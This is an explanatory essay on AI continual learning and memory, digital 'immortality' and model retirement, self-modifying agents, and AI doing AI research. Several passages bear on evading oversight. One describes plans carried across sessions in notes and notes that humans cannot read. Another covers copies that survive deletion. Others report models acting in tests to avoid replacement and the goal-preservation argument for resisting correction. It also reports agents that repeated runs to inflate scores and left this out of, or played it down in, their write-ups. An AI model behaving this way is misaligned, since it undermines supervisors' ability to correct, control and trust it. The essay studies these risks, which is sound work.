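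Developers can partly remedy this by mixing old training material with the new, or by freezing the main weights and training a small set of add-on weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation. Transformer notes that the add-ons work well for small changes but poorly for large new skills. Cost is also an obstacle, because providers save money by sharing one set of weights among customers and would lose much of that saving if each customer's copy learned separately.

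### Written notes or changed weights

Researchers disagree about whether continual learning requires changes to a model's weights. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote that developers only need to keep scaling up their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might not be as difficult as it seems. On this view, a model with a long context window and good notes can do what a person does with experience. If an agent reserves half of a million-token window for notes and adds 10,000 tokens a day, it has room for 50 days. By then, its developer may have released a better model that can read and condense the notes.

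The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle to general intelligence, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees. Much of what an experienced worker knows is hard to put into words, so notes will miss some of it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and learn from it without overwriting old memories.

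In tests, frozen models improve somewhat when they have earlier experience in the context window. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of related problems, such as 40 questions about a database with misleading column names. It compared each agent's scores with and without its earlier experience and calculated how much of the possible improvement the agent achieved. For example, an agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. The same model with a notepad achieved 18.2%. An elaborate system that maintained a playbook of lessons achieved 8.6% and cost more to run than any other. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong.

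Notes probably do worse than the full history because a system has to choose what to write down before it is clear what information will be needed. Kfir and Kfir cite a comparison that used 97 questions about past conversations. GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when it read the whole history, while ChatGPT, running the same model with its memory feature, answered 58% correctly. ChatGPT often recorded the right information and then altered it while condensing its notes. But the developers of Zep, a retrieval system, report that it beat a model reading about 115,000 tokens of history. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) adds that outside memory deteriorates as out-of-date documents and poor entries accumulate, so it needs a way to forget.

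Newer models have not closed the gap. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents kept notes but their weights were frozen. They attempted 120 professional tasks of five levels each, and had to pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt. These figures depend on the difficulty of the tasks as well as on learning, because an agent that fails the first level never attempts the other four. *AhaBench* (2026) separates the two better by comparing attempts with and without earlier experience. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 12.6 points from experience on a set of mystery puzzles, but every model lost much of its gain once it stopped receiving hints.

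Changing the weights has not proved clearly better. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one model with eight billion weights, and none handled every kind of change. A method that rewrote the model's instructions raised its accuracy on finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology, so a kind of catastrophic forgetting can occur with written instructions too. A training method that used the model's previous version as a teacher preserved its old skills through the same sequence, but learning recent changes to Wikipedia corrupted its knowledge of facts that had not changed. Among the methods that altered the weights, reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, worked best for changed facts but did badly at predicting share prices, where the rewards were mostly noise.

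Google has tried to combine fast and slow learning in one model. Its Titans design adds a small memory module that changes its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. A later design, Nested Learning, has layers that update at different speeds. Liu thinks Nested Learning probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". The largest version mentioned in Transformer had 1.3 billion weights.

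For now, long contexts and notes have the advantage of already working to some extent on the best models, but the strongest result in Asawa and colleagues' tests achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Better note-taking may close that gap. If it does not, the case for changing the weights will become much stronger.

### What memory does to oversight

A system with a million-token context window can draw a conclusion from passages scattered over 750,000 words. A reviewer who reads four words a second would need 52 hours to read the whole text once. The reviewer can ask for the passages behind the conclusion and check only those, but this will not reveal a passage that the system ignored or left out. AgentLongBench suggests that the models of 2025 were poor at combining scattered evidence, so the difficulty of checking their conclusions has been smaller than their context windows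 imply, but it will grow as models get better at using the text in those windows.

Outside storage also lets a system carry a plan from one session to the next, because an instance can leave instructions for a later one. Without that storage, every instance starts from the same weights, and any plan it makes is lost with its context. A supervisor who reviews each session separately could miss a plan spread over twenty sessions that are each harmless on their own. If copies pool what they learn, the supervisor also has to review activity across instances.

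But written memory also lets supervisors read what an agent has chosen to remember, which they can never do with a human employee. At 49 megabytes per user per year, a company can afford to log everything, and a program can search the log in seconds. Supervisors can compare today's notes with yesterday's, limit how much an agent may keep and for how long, and delete entries. In Passi and Singh's terms, these powers improve both observation and control.

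Storing what a model learns in notes also helps with the problem of out-of-date safety tests, which the computer scientist Yejin Choi raised in January 2026. Testers can repeat the tests with the notes loaded, and deleting the notes restores the model they originally tested. If the learning is stored in the weights instead, every update produces an untested model, and a provider with separate weights for each customer would have to test each customer's model.

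It is also hard to confirm that something has been erased from the weights. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact it had once learned. The original training had made the model assign a higher probability to a sentence stating the fact, and in the median case 69% of that increase remained. They studied accidental forgetting, not deliberate removal, but the result suggests that a model's failure to answer questions about a dangerous fact is weak evidence that the fact is gone.

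Supervisors would lose much of their access to systems' memories if those memories were kept in a form that people cannot read. A KV cache is one such form, and Titans' memory module is another. Epoch AI suggests that a trained KV cache might hold practical know-how better than a written summary. Kfir and Kfir propose saving the cache from every session so that an assistant can reload it quickly, but they keep the original text as the authoritative record because a saved cache becomes useless when the model changes. Keeping the text would also help supervisors see what went into the memory, though not how the model had interpreted it.

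Notes in ordinary words could become unreadable too. If developers reward a model for notes that are both short and useful to later instances, the notes may turn into a shorthand that only the model can follow. A token takes up 0.33 megabytes of fast memory in Llama 3 70B's context window but only a few bytes on disk, so the pressure to be brief comes mainly from the context window. More working memory would make a system more capable, but it would also let developers insist on notes long and plain enough for a person to check.

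## Would a digital system be effectively immortal?

A language model can outlast every computer that has run it, because its weights are a file that people can copy. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks that this durability and the ability of copies to share what they learn may make digital intelligence superior to human intelligence.

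### Mortal and immortal computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton calls a model on digital hardware immortal because its knowledge does not depend on any one machine. The same program gives the same results on different machines. This requires each transistor to behave exactly as expected, so engineers run transistors at high power and factories make them very precisely.

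An analogue computer could use much less energy than a digital one. In Brindle's interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton describes a circuit that does the multiplications in a neural network. It represents the incoming numbers as voltages and the weights as conductances, which measure how easily current flows. The current through each connection is the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in one wire add up, so the circuit multiplies and adds without digital logic.

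The drawback is that no two analogue circuits are quite alike. Suppose a component that should have a value of 2.4 behaves like 2.3 on one chip and 2.5 on another. A network that learns on one chip adjusts its other weights to make up for the error, and those adjustments are wrong for the other chip. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) concludes that each such network is tied to its own hardware. When the hardware dies, the knowledge dies too, and Hinton calls this mortal computation. (Chips built for a single model, like those from Taalas, are still digital, so their maker can build another from the same file.)

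The brain is a low-power mortal computer of this kind. A complete list of the connection strengths between one person's neurons would be useless in another person's brain, because that person's neurons work slightly differently and are connected differently.

An old analogue machine could still teach a new one, which would adjust itself until its outputs matched. Hinton calls this "slow and painful". The LessWrong contributor the gears to ascension (2023) suggests in *Hinton* that scanning the old chip as well might give a better replica than teaching alone, though never an exact one. If that worked, analogue knowledge would be hard but not impossible to copy, though no experiment yet supports the suggestion. Another commenter doubted that many people would want a mortal machine unless it were several orders of magnitude cheaper, because a digital model is so easy to duplicate.

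### How copies pool what they learn

Each weight does the same job in every copy of a digital model, so copies that study different material can combine the changes that learning makes to their weights:

new weight = old weight + (sum of the changes proposed by n copies) ÷ n

If one copy's experience would raise a weight from 2.4 to 2.5 and a second copy's would leave it at 2.4, both copies set it to 2.45. They average every weight this way and then continue from the same values. A thousand copies can work through a thousand sets of documents at once, and each learns something from all of them.

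People have to share knowledge through language. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits and that people are lucky to exchange 10 bits a second. Updating every weight in a model with 70 billion two-byte weights means sending 1.1 trillion bits. A network link running at 400 gigabits a second could send them in under three seconds, while a person speaking at 10 bits a second would need about 3,500 years.

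These figures exaggerate the difference in learning. Most of the trillion bits describe tiny adjustments, whereas an expert can learn a great deal from a short sentence because they already know the subject. Hinton's own estimates of the advantage range from millions of times, in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, to billions in the interview. Averaging also dilutes rare experiences, so if only one copy in a thousand comes across a fact, the resulting change is divided by a thousand.

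Pooling works directly only between copies that have the same structure and stay closely in step. Genewein and colleagues limit the sharing of raw learning signals to such groups, and add that watching a record of another agent's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. The mechanism Hinton describes is in daily use, but today's leading models pool learning mainly during training because their developers freeze the weights at release. A million deployed instances do not yet learn from one another in this way.

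### Why this worried Hinton more than speed

In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, Hinton says that for 49 of his 50 years working on neural networks, he believed brains were better than the machines imitating them. At Google he looked for a learning method that would suit analogue hardware. The standard method, backpropagation, works backwards from an error to find how much each weight contributed, which requires an accurate description of the calculation. That is hard to get for an analogue chip because of its quirks. Hinton tried an alternative, the forward-forward algorithm, which can adapt to the quirks without a description of them. When he scaled it up, it did much worse than backpropagation.

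Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-4 appeared at about the same time. Hinton had assumed that making artificial networks more like brains would improve them, but he now thought that digital networks might already learn better than brains because they could share weights. Brindle quotes him comparing the experience to a game of Go in which the player who seems to be surrounding the opponent suddenly turns out to be surrounded.

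This argument depends little on chip speed. A single fast mind would still have to collect all its own experience and would often have to wait for the outside world. A thousand copies working at human speed could wait for a thousand experiments at the same time, pool the results and keep them after their machines had worn out. People also accumulate knowledge over generations, but every new person has to spend decades learning part of it.

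Hinton concludes that people would be unlikely to stop a digital superintelligence if it ever wanted to take control, so the most urgent research problem is ensuring that it never wants to. This conclusion depends on the system pursuing goals of its own and being able to act on them. Immortality and pooled knowledge are not enough by themselves, since a library also outlasts its readers and holds more than any of them know, but has no goals and cannot act.

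### Weights, instances and goals

"Immortal" can refer to a model's weights, to a running instance with its memories, or to a set of goals, and any of these can end while another continues.

An instance consists of the weights plus everything in its context window. Saving it can take little storage, because a million tokens of text take up only a few megabytes, and the model can rebuild its much larger working memory by rereading the text. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman propose that developers of the most advanced systems store the full state of every instance when it stops, in case such systems turn out to have interests that matter morally. Where this is too expensive, they would keep enough to reconstruct the final state exactly, including random seeds and users' keystrokes. They suggest a storage budget of perhaps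 0.1% of the cost of running the system.

Reconstructing a system exactly is harder than copying a file. Computers round numbers, and different chips may add the same numbers in a different order. At the usual 16 digits of precision, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks and everything it writes afterwards. Two copies may therefore answer the same question differently, even though they have the same knowledge and tendencies.

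A language model's goals can come from training, which stores them in the weights, or from instructions in its context. If an agent passes its notes to a newer model, that model can continue the task after the old weights are no longer used.

| Event | Weights | Running instance | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server fails during a task | Survive in other copies | Ends, unless someone saved its text | Trained goals survive, but the task may be lost |
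| A company retires a model and archives it | Survive, unused | All instances end | Have no effect until someone restarts the model |
| A newer model takes over an agent's notes | Replaced | The record continues under a different model | The task continues, but trained goals may differ |
| A developer retrains the model | Changed | Can resume from its saved text | May change |

A goal that does not refer to the agent itself stays the same when the agent is copied. Every copy of a system with the goal "make sure this bridge gets built" has the same aim, but "make sure I get paid" gives each copy a different aim because "I" refers to a different copy. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying a system with the first kind of goal produces a population with identical motives. For such a system, the end of one instance matters only if it makes the goal less likely to be achieved. Whether a goal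 survives self-modification is a separate problem.

### Retired models at Anthropic and OpenAI

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that Anthropic cannot keep all these models running because the cost and complexity rise roughly in proportion to the number it serves. Storing the weights is cheap by comparison. Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records its preferences, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users attached to particular models.

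Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, 22 months after its release, following its full retirement process. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a retired model as one that no longer answers requests. Yet *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paid users can still talk to the model and that Anthropic publishes essays it writes. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models. Retirement dates can also depend on the seller, since Amazon and Google set their own for some of the Claude models they offer.

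OpenAI has retired its models in several ways. When GPT-4 left ChatGPT in 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the company would keep its weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians (LatestLY). OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after paying users complained. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Developers could still use it through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

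Access through the API is ending too. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists the original GPT-4o of May 2024 among the versions due to stop that day, along with versions that customers had trained further. The remaining GPT-4o service is due to end on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). A customer who cannot download a specially trained model loses it when the service ends, even if OpenAI keeps the file.

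Some users are still campaigning to save GPT-4o. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a proposal by a user called BlueBeba that OpenAI publish the weights of models it has stopped developing. OpenAI could keep its training data and methods private. Publishing the weights would probably do more to preserve GPT-4o than any company archive, but OpenAI could not recall copies that people had downloaded.

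### Chips, power and software

The hardware that runs a model does not last long. Large technology companies assume in their accounts that a server stays useful for about five or six years, partly because old machines break and partly because better ones replace them. A system meant to run for a century would need to move to new machines about 17 times. Developers withdrew Opus 3 and GPT-4o from their main services for commercial reasons after less than two years, well before the chips were likely to wear out.

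Failures are common in large groups of chips. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Faults in the chips and their attached memory caused 220 of them. That rate is equivalent to a fault in about 9% of the chips each year, or around 25 faults a day in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Training works chips hard and many faults do not destroy them, so the share that fail permanently each year is probably lower. Meta regularly saved its progress, so each failure lost some work but not the model.

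This kind of durability depends on people replacing broken parts. Without replacements, a permanent failure rate of 9% a year would leave only half the chips working after a little over seven years. At 3% a year, it would take about 23 years to lose half. A running system also needs continuous electricity. Hinton told his interviewer that an AI which took over "would need people for a while to run the power stations". Capable robots could eventually do that work, but they would need factories and spare parts of their own.

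Stored weights need no electricity, but running them requires a program that arranges the numbers into layers, the table that converts text into tokens, and code that works on the available chips. In a discussion of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one commenter suggests restarting old models from time to time and notes that this costs more if the old software is difficult to install. With good documentation, a programmer can rewrite the software for new machines. An archive might still lack something essential if nobody has tried to restart the model from it.

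### Three copies and a shared weakness

Copies protect a model well if they fail independently. Suppose a company keeps three, each with a 1% chance of loss in a year, and replaces any lost copy at the end of the year. The chance of losing all three in the same year is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Over a century, the chance of losing the model would be about one in 10,000, compared with 63% for a single copy.

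Now suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that destroys every copy at once. For instance, the three copies might be in different countries but still depend on the same administrator's password.

| Number of copies | Yearly chance of total loss, independent failures only | With a 1-in-1,000 shared cause as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
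| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

With three copies, the shared cause makes total loss a thousand times more likely, and adding seven more copies barely helps. The chance of losing the model over a century rises to almost 10%. The 1-in-1,000 figure is only illustrative, but it shows why the estimate of the shared risk matters much more than the number of copies.

The copies in a real archive share many weaknesses. If a company encrypts every copy with the same key, losing the key destroys them all. A software fault can spread the same damage to every backup, and a court or an owner can order all the copies deleted. Anthropic's promise lasts only while the company exists, so bankruptcy could threaten every copy it holds. Bostrom and Shulman warn that digital minds may be exposed to cyberattacks that exploit one vulnerability in many copies at once, and that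 rare, very large attacks could account for much of the expected damage. Identical copies also share any flaw in the model itself, so an input that makes one malfunction may do the same to all.

### A system that can wait

A system without a fixed lifespan could, in principle, wait for better conditions. Its supervisors will change jobs, retire and die, and their successors may know less about why a restriction exists. Genewein and colleagues note that operators can halt a digital system for any length of time and resume it where it stopped, which would suit it to long space voyages. No time would pass for the system while it was halted, even if the halt lasted a century.

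But a stopped system cannot watch for an opportunity, so a person or another program has to restart it at the right moment. It also becomes weaker relative to its surroundings while it waits. A model from 2026 restarted in 2036 would face ten years of improvements in other models and in security. A system that keeps running and learning benefits more from waiting, but supervisors have more chances to detect it.

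A system that expects to be replaced might even act early, since its successor may not share its goals. Anthropic reports that some of its models have acted in tests to avoid replacement. It hopes to reduce this risk through training and by making retirement less final. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) finds that older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. Training them to give calmer answers could produce the same pattern, so their stated attitudes are weak evidence of how they would act.

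Copying could also make institutions harder to change. Bostrom and Shulman imagine exact copies of a digital mind permanently enforcing a constitution or treaty. This could protect minority rights or keep a tyranny in power, and the enforcers would never die and be replaced by people with other ideas. Legal punishment relies on individuals fearing for themselves, so it might not deter the copies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that sanctions may have to target a group's goals or its creators instead.

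### Deletion, pausing and rollback

Keeping many copies protects a digital system from deliberate deletion as well as accidental loss. If supervisors have a 99% chance of finding and deleting each copy, they have a 37% chance of removing all of 100 copies and about a 0.004% chance of removing all of 1,000. Even a model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up only two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Supervisors are more likely to find copies that are running, because those need scarce chips and a lot of power. They may therefore be able to stop a model from running on a large scale without ever being sure that they have deleted every copy.

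Because a digital system is durable, supervisors who control its copies can pause it in the middle of a task and resume it later, which no employer can do to a person. While it is paused, the system gains nothing from thinking 10,000 times faster than they do. Supervisors might hesitate to stop a system on weak evidence if stopping destroyed it, but a pause is reversible, so a mistaken one causes only lost time and whatever harm comes from interrupting the work.

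Supervisors can restore a saved copy of a model to the same state as often as they like and change one detail of a test each time, whereas a person would remember the earlier attempts. If the model does something dangerous in one run out of a thousand, 1,000 independent runs have a 63% chance of revealing it, and 3,000 runs have a 95% chance. This works only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Bostrom and Shulman add that an attacker with a copy could run the same kind of experiment to find a weakness, then exploit it in every other copy.

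Supervisors can also compare versions of a system. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state of a digital mind could review later changes to it and approve or veto them. The earlier version would be well informed about whether its successor had drifted, but it would probably miss any fault they shared, so people would still need an independent check.

Developers already roll back AI systems. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and returned users to an earlier version. It could do this because it still had the earlier weights and the fault was obvious within days. A subtler fault might go unnoticed for a year, and supervisors would then have to work out which saved version was the last one without it. Restoring old weights also does not undo what the system has already done, such as sending messages. If the system has changed other software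 or left notes for later instances, supervisors have to find and reverse those changes separately.

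## Can a system rewrite itself, and what does that do to oversight?

Restoring an earlier version of a system helps only if supervisors know when it changed and what changed. Tracking this is easy when a developer releases a new model every few months, but much harder when a system edits itself, because it may go through dozens of versions in a week. "Self-modification" can mean anything from adding a line to a file of notes to designing a replacement.

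### Four kinds of change

The easiest things for an agent to change are its prompts, notes and tools. An agent running at GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed can write a thousand-token tool in about 20 seconds and use it immediately. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which repairs software and revises its own tools while it works.

An agent can also change the program around the model. This is ordinary code that controls what the model reads, which commands it may run, how many attempts it makes and which answer it submits. Writing a new version may take minutes, but testing whether it is better takes hours because the new version has to attempt many tasks.

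Retraining the weights takes more computing power. In 2026 Epoch AI gave two AI agents 3,000 GPU-hours each, equivalent to 30 hours on 100 chips, to develop a new training method. The agents ran the experiments without help, but they were not retraining themselves.

Designing and training a successor takes by far the most computation. Meta reported on 54 days of Llama 3 training, which used about 21 million GPU-hours, some 7,000 times what Epoch AI gave each agent. The LessWrong contributor gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that outsiders usually estimate the largest training runs take three to four months. AI systems write code for this work, and Genewein and colleagues think they are plausibly already improving the training data for the next generation, but people still direct the work.

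| What changes | Rough cost | Time for one change | Do systems do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, notes and tools | A few thousand tokens | Seconds to minutes | Yes, while they work |
| The program around the model | Tens to hundreds of test tasks | Hours | Yes, in research systems |
| The model's weights | Up to thousands of GPU-hours, or more | Hours to weeks | Agents run training experiments, but leading models do not retrain themselves in service |
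| A successor | Tens of millions of GPU-hours | Months | AI does part of the work |

### What an editable mind could gain

A mind with access to its own code could replace a slow algorithm with a better one as soon as somebody published it. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The mind might also design new faculties, such as a sense that perceives program code the way vision perceives scenes. A faculty for designing faculties would help with all the others. The mind could also make thousands of copies of itself, change each one differently, test them and delete the failures.

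Production planning is a precisely defined problem, so the 43,000-fold gain is weak evidence of how far anyone could speed up a mind. Sotala also adds the condition that the mind must understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes make sense. Language models don't meet this condition for their weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. The code around the model is readable, which helps explain why most self-modifying agents modify that code instead.

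Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, adds that not every gain in performance counts as recursive improvement. A system that buys more memory performs better without getting better at improving itself. For the change to count, the system would have to design a better kind of memory. Yampolskiy was answering the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who had argued that easy improvements come first and that even an endless series of improvements might add up to a limited gain, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2.

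Yampolskiy replied that diminishing returns need not impose a limit, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows forever. But the sum grows so slowly that it passes 10 only at the 12,367th term, which a system making one such improvement a day would take about 34 years to reach. For supervisors, the size and timing of the first few improvements matter more than whether the series has a limit.

### Changing only after a proof

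In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that would never make a change for the worse. His Gödel machine, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) summarises it, searches for proofs about its own code. It rewrites that code only when it has proved that

expected utility with the rewrite > expected utility without it

Utility here is a number that measures how well the machine achieves its purpose. The machine may rewrite any part of itself on these terms, including the part that searches for proofs.

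The idea would suit supervisors well because every change would come with a proof they could check, and checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. But a valid proof can still allow a disastrous change if it starts from a false description of the world, or from a measure of utility that leaves out something people care about.

A proof about today's models would need premises that nobody can supply. It would need an exact description of how the model behaves, which depends on billions of trained numbers, and of its surroundings, which include its users and the internet. It would also need a formula for what developers mean by "helpful" or "safe". *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which looks like an obvious benefit to a coding agent but may confuse a model whose training did not prepare it for that tool.

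Better theorem-proving has not removed this obstacle. AI systems now write long proofs that a computer can check, and Genewein and colleagues mention a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. Mathematicians had already stated that conjecture exactly, but nobody has stated exactly what it means for a change to a system's weights to do no harm.

### A coding agent that tests instead

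Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with experiment. Their system starts with a single coding agent, built around a frozen model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
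3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it no longer runs, or can no longer edit code, the system discards it.
4. Agents that pass attempt 50 more tasks, and the most promising then attempt a further 140.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the original agent. It had learned to view files by line and replace exact passages instead of whole files. It also made several attempts at a problem and used a second model call to choose among them. One run took about two weeks.

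Two comparisons suggest that self-editing and the archive both helped. When the original agent did all the editing, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only its latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder. The line of versions that led to the best agent got worse twice, at cycles 4 and 56, before it overtook everything else in the archive.

Zhang and colleagues then put other models into the original program and into the improved one.

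| Model | Original program | Improved program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used during the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The gain is real, but choosing the best of many agents on a small test exaggerates it. On Polyglot, a second set of programming problems, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection and 30.7% on the full set. The original agent scored about 14% on both. The best SWE-bench agent roughly matched the leading human-designed open-source agent but trailed the best commercial ones.

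The Darwin Gödel Machine also could not retrain its model or change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves.

The design assumes that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself. This is a small-scale version of what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing their successors. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between the two abilities, so an agent with a high score may have poor descendants. Its developers therefore judge each agent by the estimated performance of its descendants. The mismatch doesn't refute the proportionality thesis for more capable systems, but it means a rising benchmark score is weak evidence that each improvement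 makes the system better at improving itself.

### Would a system keep its goals?

Suppose a system wants to build as many bridges as possible and considers a change that would make it want to build tunnels instead. It has to judge the change by its current goal. It would build fewer bridges if it wanted tunnels, so it rejects the change, however good it might become at building tunnels. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Bostrom are the best-known proponents of this argument, which applies to almost any goal. It applies equally to changes that people propose, so a system that protects its goals from its own mistakes also has a reason to resist a supervisor who wants to correct those goals.

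The argument assumes a system that has stable goals and can foresee how a change would affect them. Today's language models fit this only loosely, because what they pursue depends partly on instructions in the context window. A system that wants to preserve its goals may also be unable to. Sotala describes two methods it might use. It could try to prove that the change leaves its goals intact, which faces the same obstacle as the Gödel machine, or it could make altered copies and test them intensively, as human safety testers do now.

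A system that understood this might be reluctant to retrain itself or build a successor, since it could not be sure what goals the result would have. It would have less reason to worry about adding a tool. The drive to preserve goals could therefore slow the most powerful kinds of self-modification until people or machines learned how to check a mind's goals reliably.

Self-editing can also fail in the opposite way. A mind can alter itself so that its goals only seem to be achieved, which researchers call wireheading. Sotala's example is an uploaded person who is distressed that friends may die and edits in the delusion that they will always be alive. Afterwards, the person may see nothing to repair. A process that keeps whatever scores highest has a related weakness, because a change can raise the score without improving the work.

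### How much AI research AI can do

How soon a system could design its own successor depends on how well AI does AI research. On well-defined tasks, progress has been very fast. Import AI (2026) reports estimates by the research organisation METR of the length of task that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

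*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the Epoch AI experiment, which tested a different ability, originating a research idea. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent something that improved a model as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access and had never seen that method.

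GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's brought no improvement. A generous reading would put Sol's share at 35%, but its method made training much slower, and part of its score came from repeating almost identical runs. Fable 5 also repeated runs, which it described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Repeats can raise a score even when the method is useless, because the best of ten randomly varying results is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

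Newer models that probably knew the human method from training did better but still fell short of it, so carrying out an idea was difficult, as well as having one. The experiment covers only one method, and another might give quite different percentages. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar pattern in two other cases. In each, agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

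AI can speed up research considerably without originating much of it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a training program run faster with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covers only one task and doesn't compare either model with working unaided.

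#### Falling loss

The most striking sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model's loss is its average surprise at each token of text it has not seen before:

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

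In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

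These figures don't conflict with Epoch AI's, because the two results measure different things. Epoch AI tested whether an AI system working alone could invent a method. Loss measures how good the finished base model is, regardless of what improved it. It would fall if people had better ideas, if the company bought more chips, or if AI helped human researchers work faster. Epoch AI also asked for a technique to use after pretraining, so even a brilliant answer would not have changed pretraining loss.

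gw offers an explanation for the faster fall in which AI help plays no special part. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and the model it trained around March 2026 combined two years of delayed human research. It then had enough spare computing power for several quick increases in scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same pretraining loss, which fits this account. But a backlog can explain a single jump better than it can explain years of rapid progress, so OpenAI's next few models should help to settle the matter.

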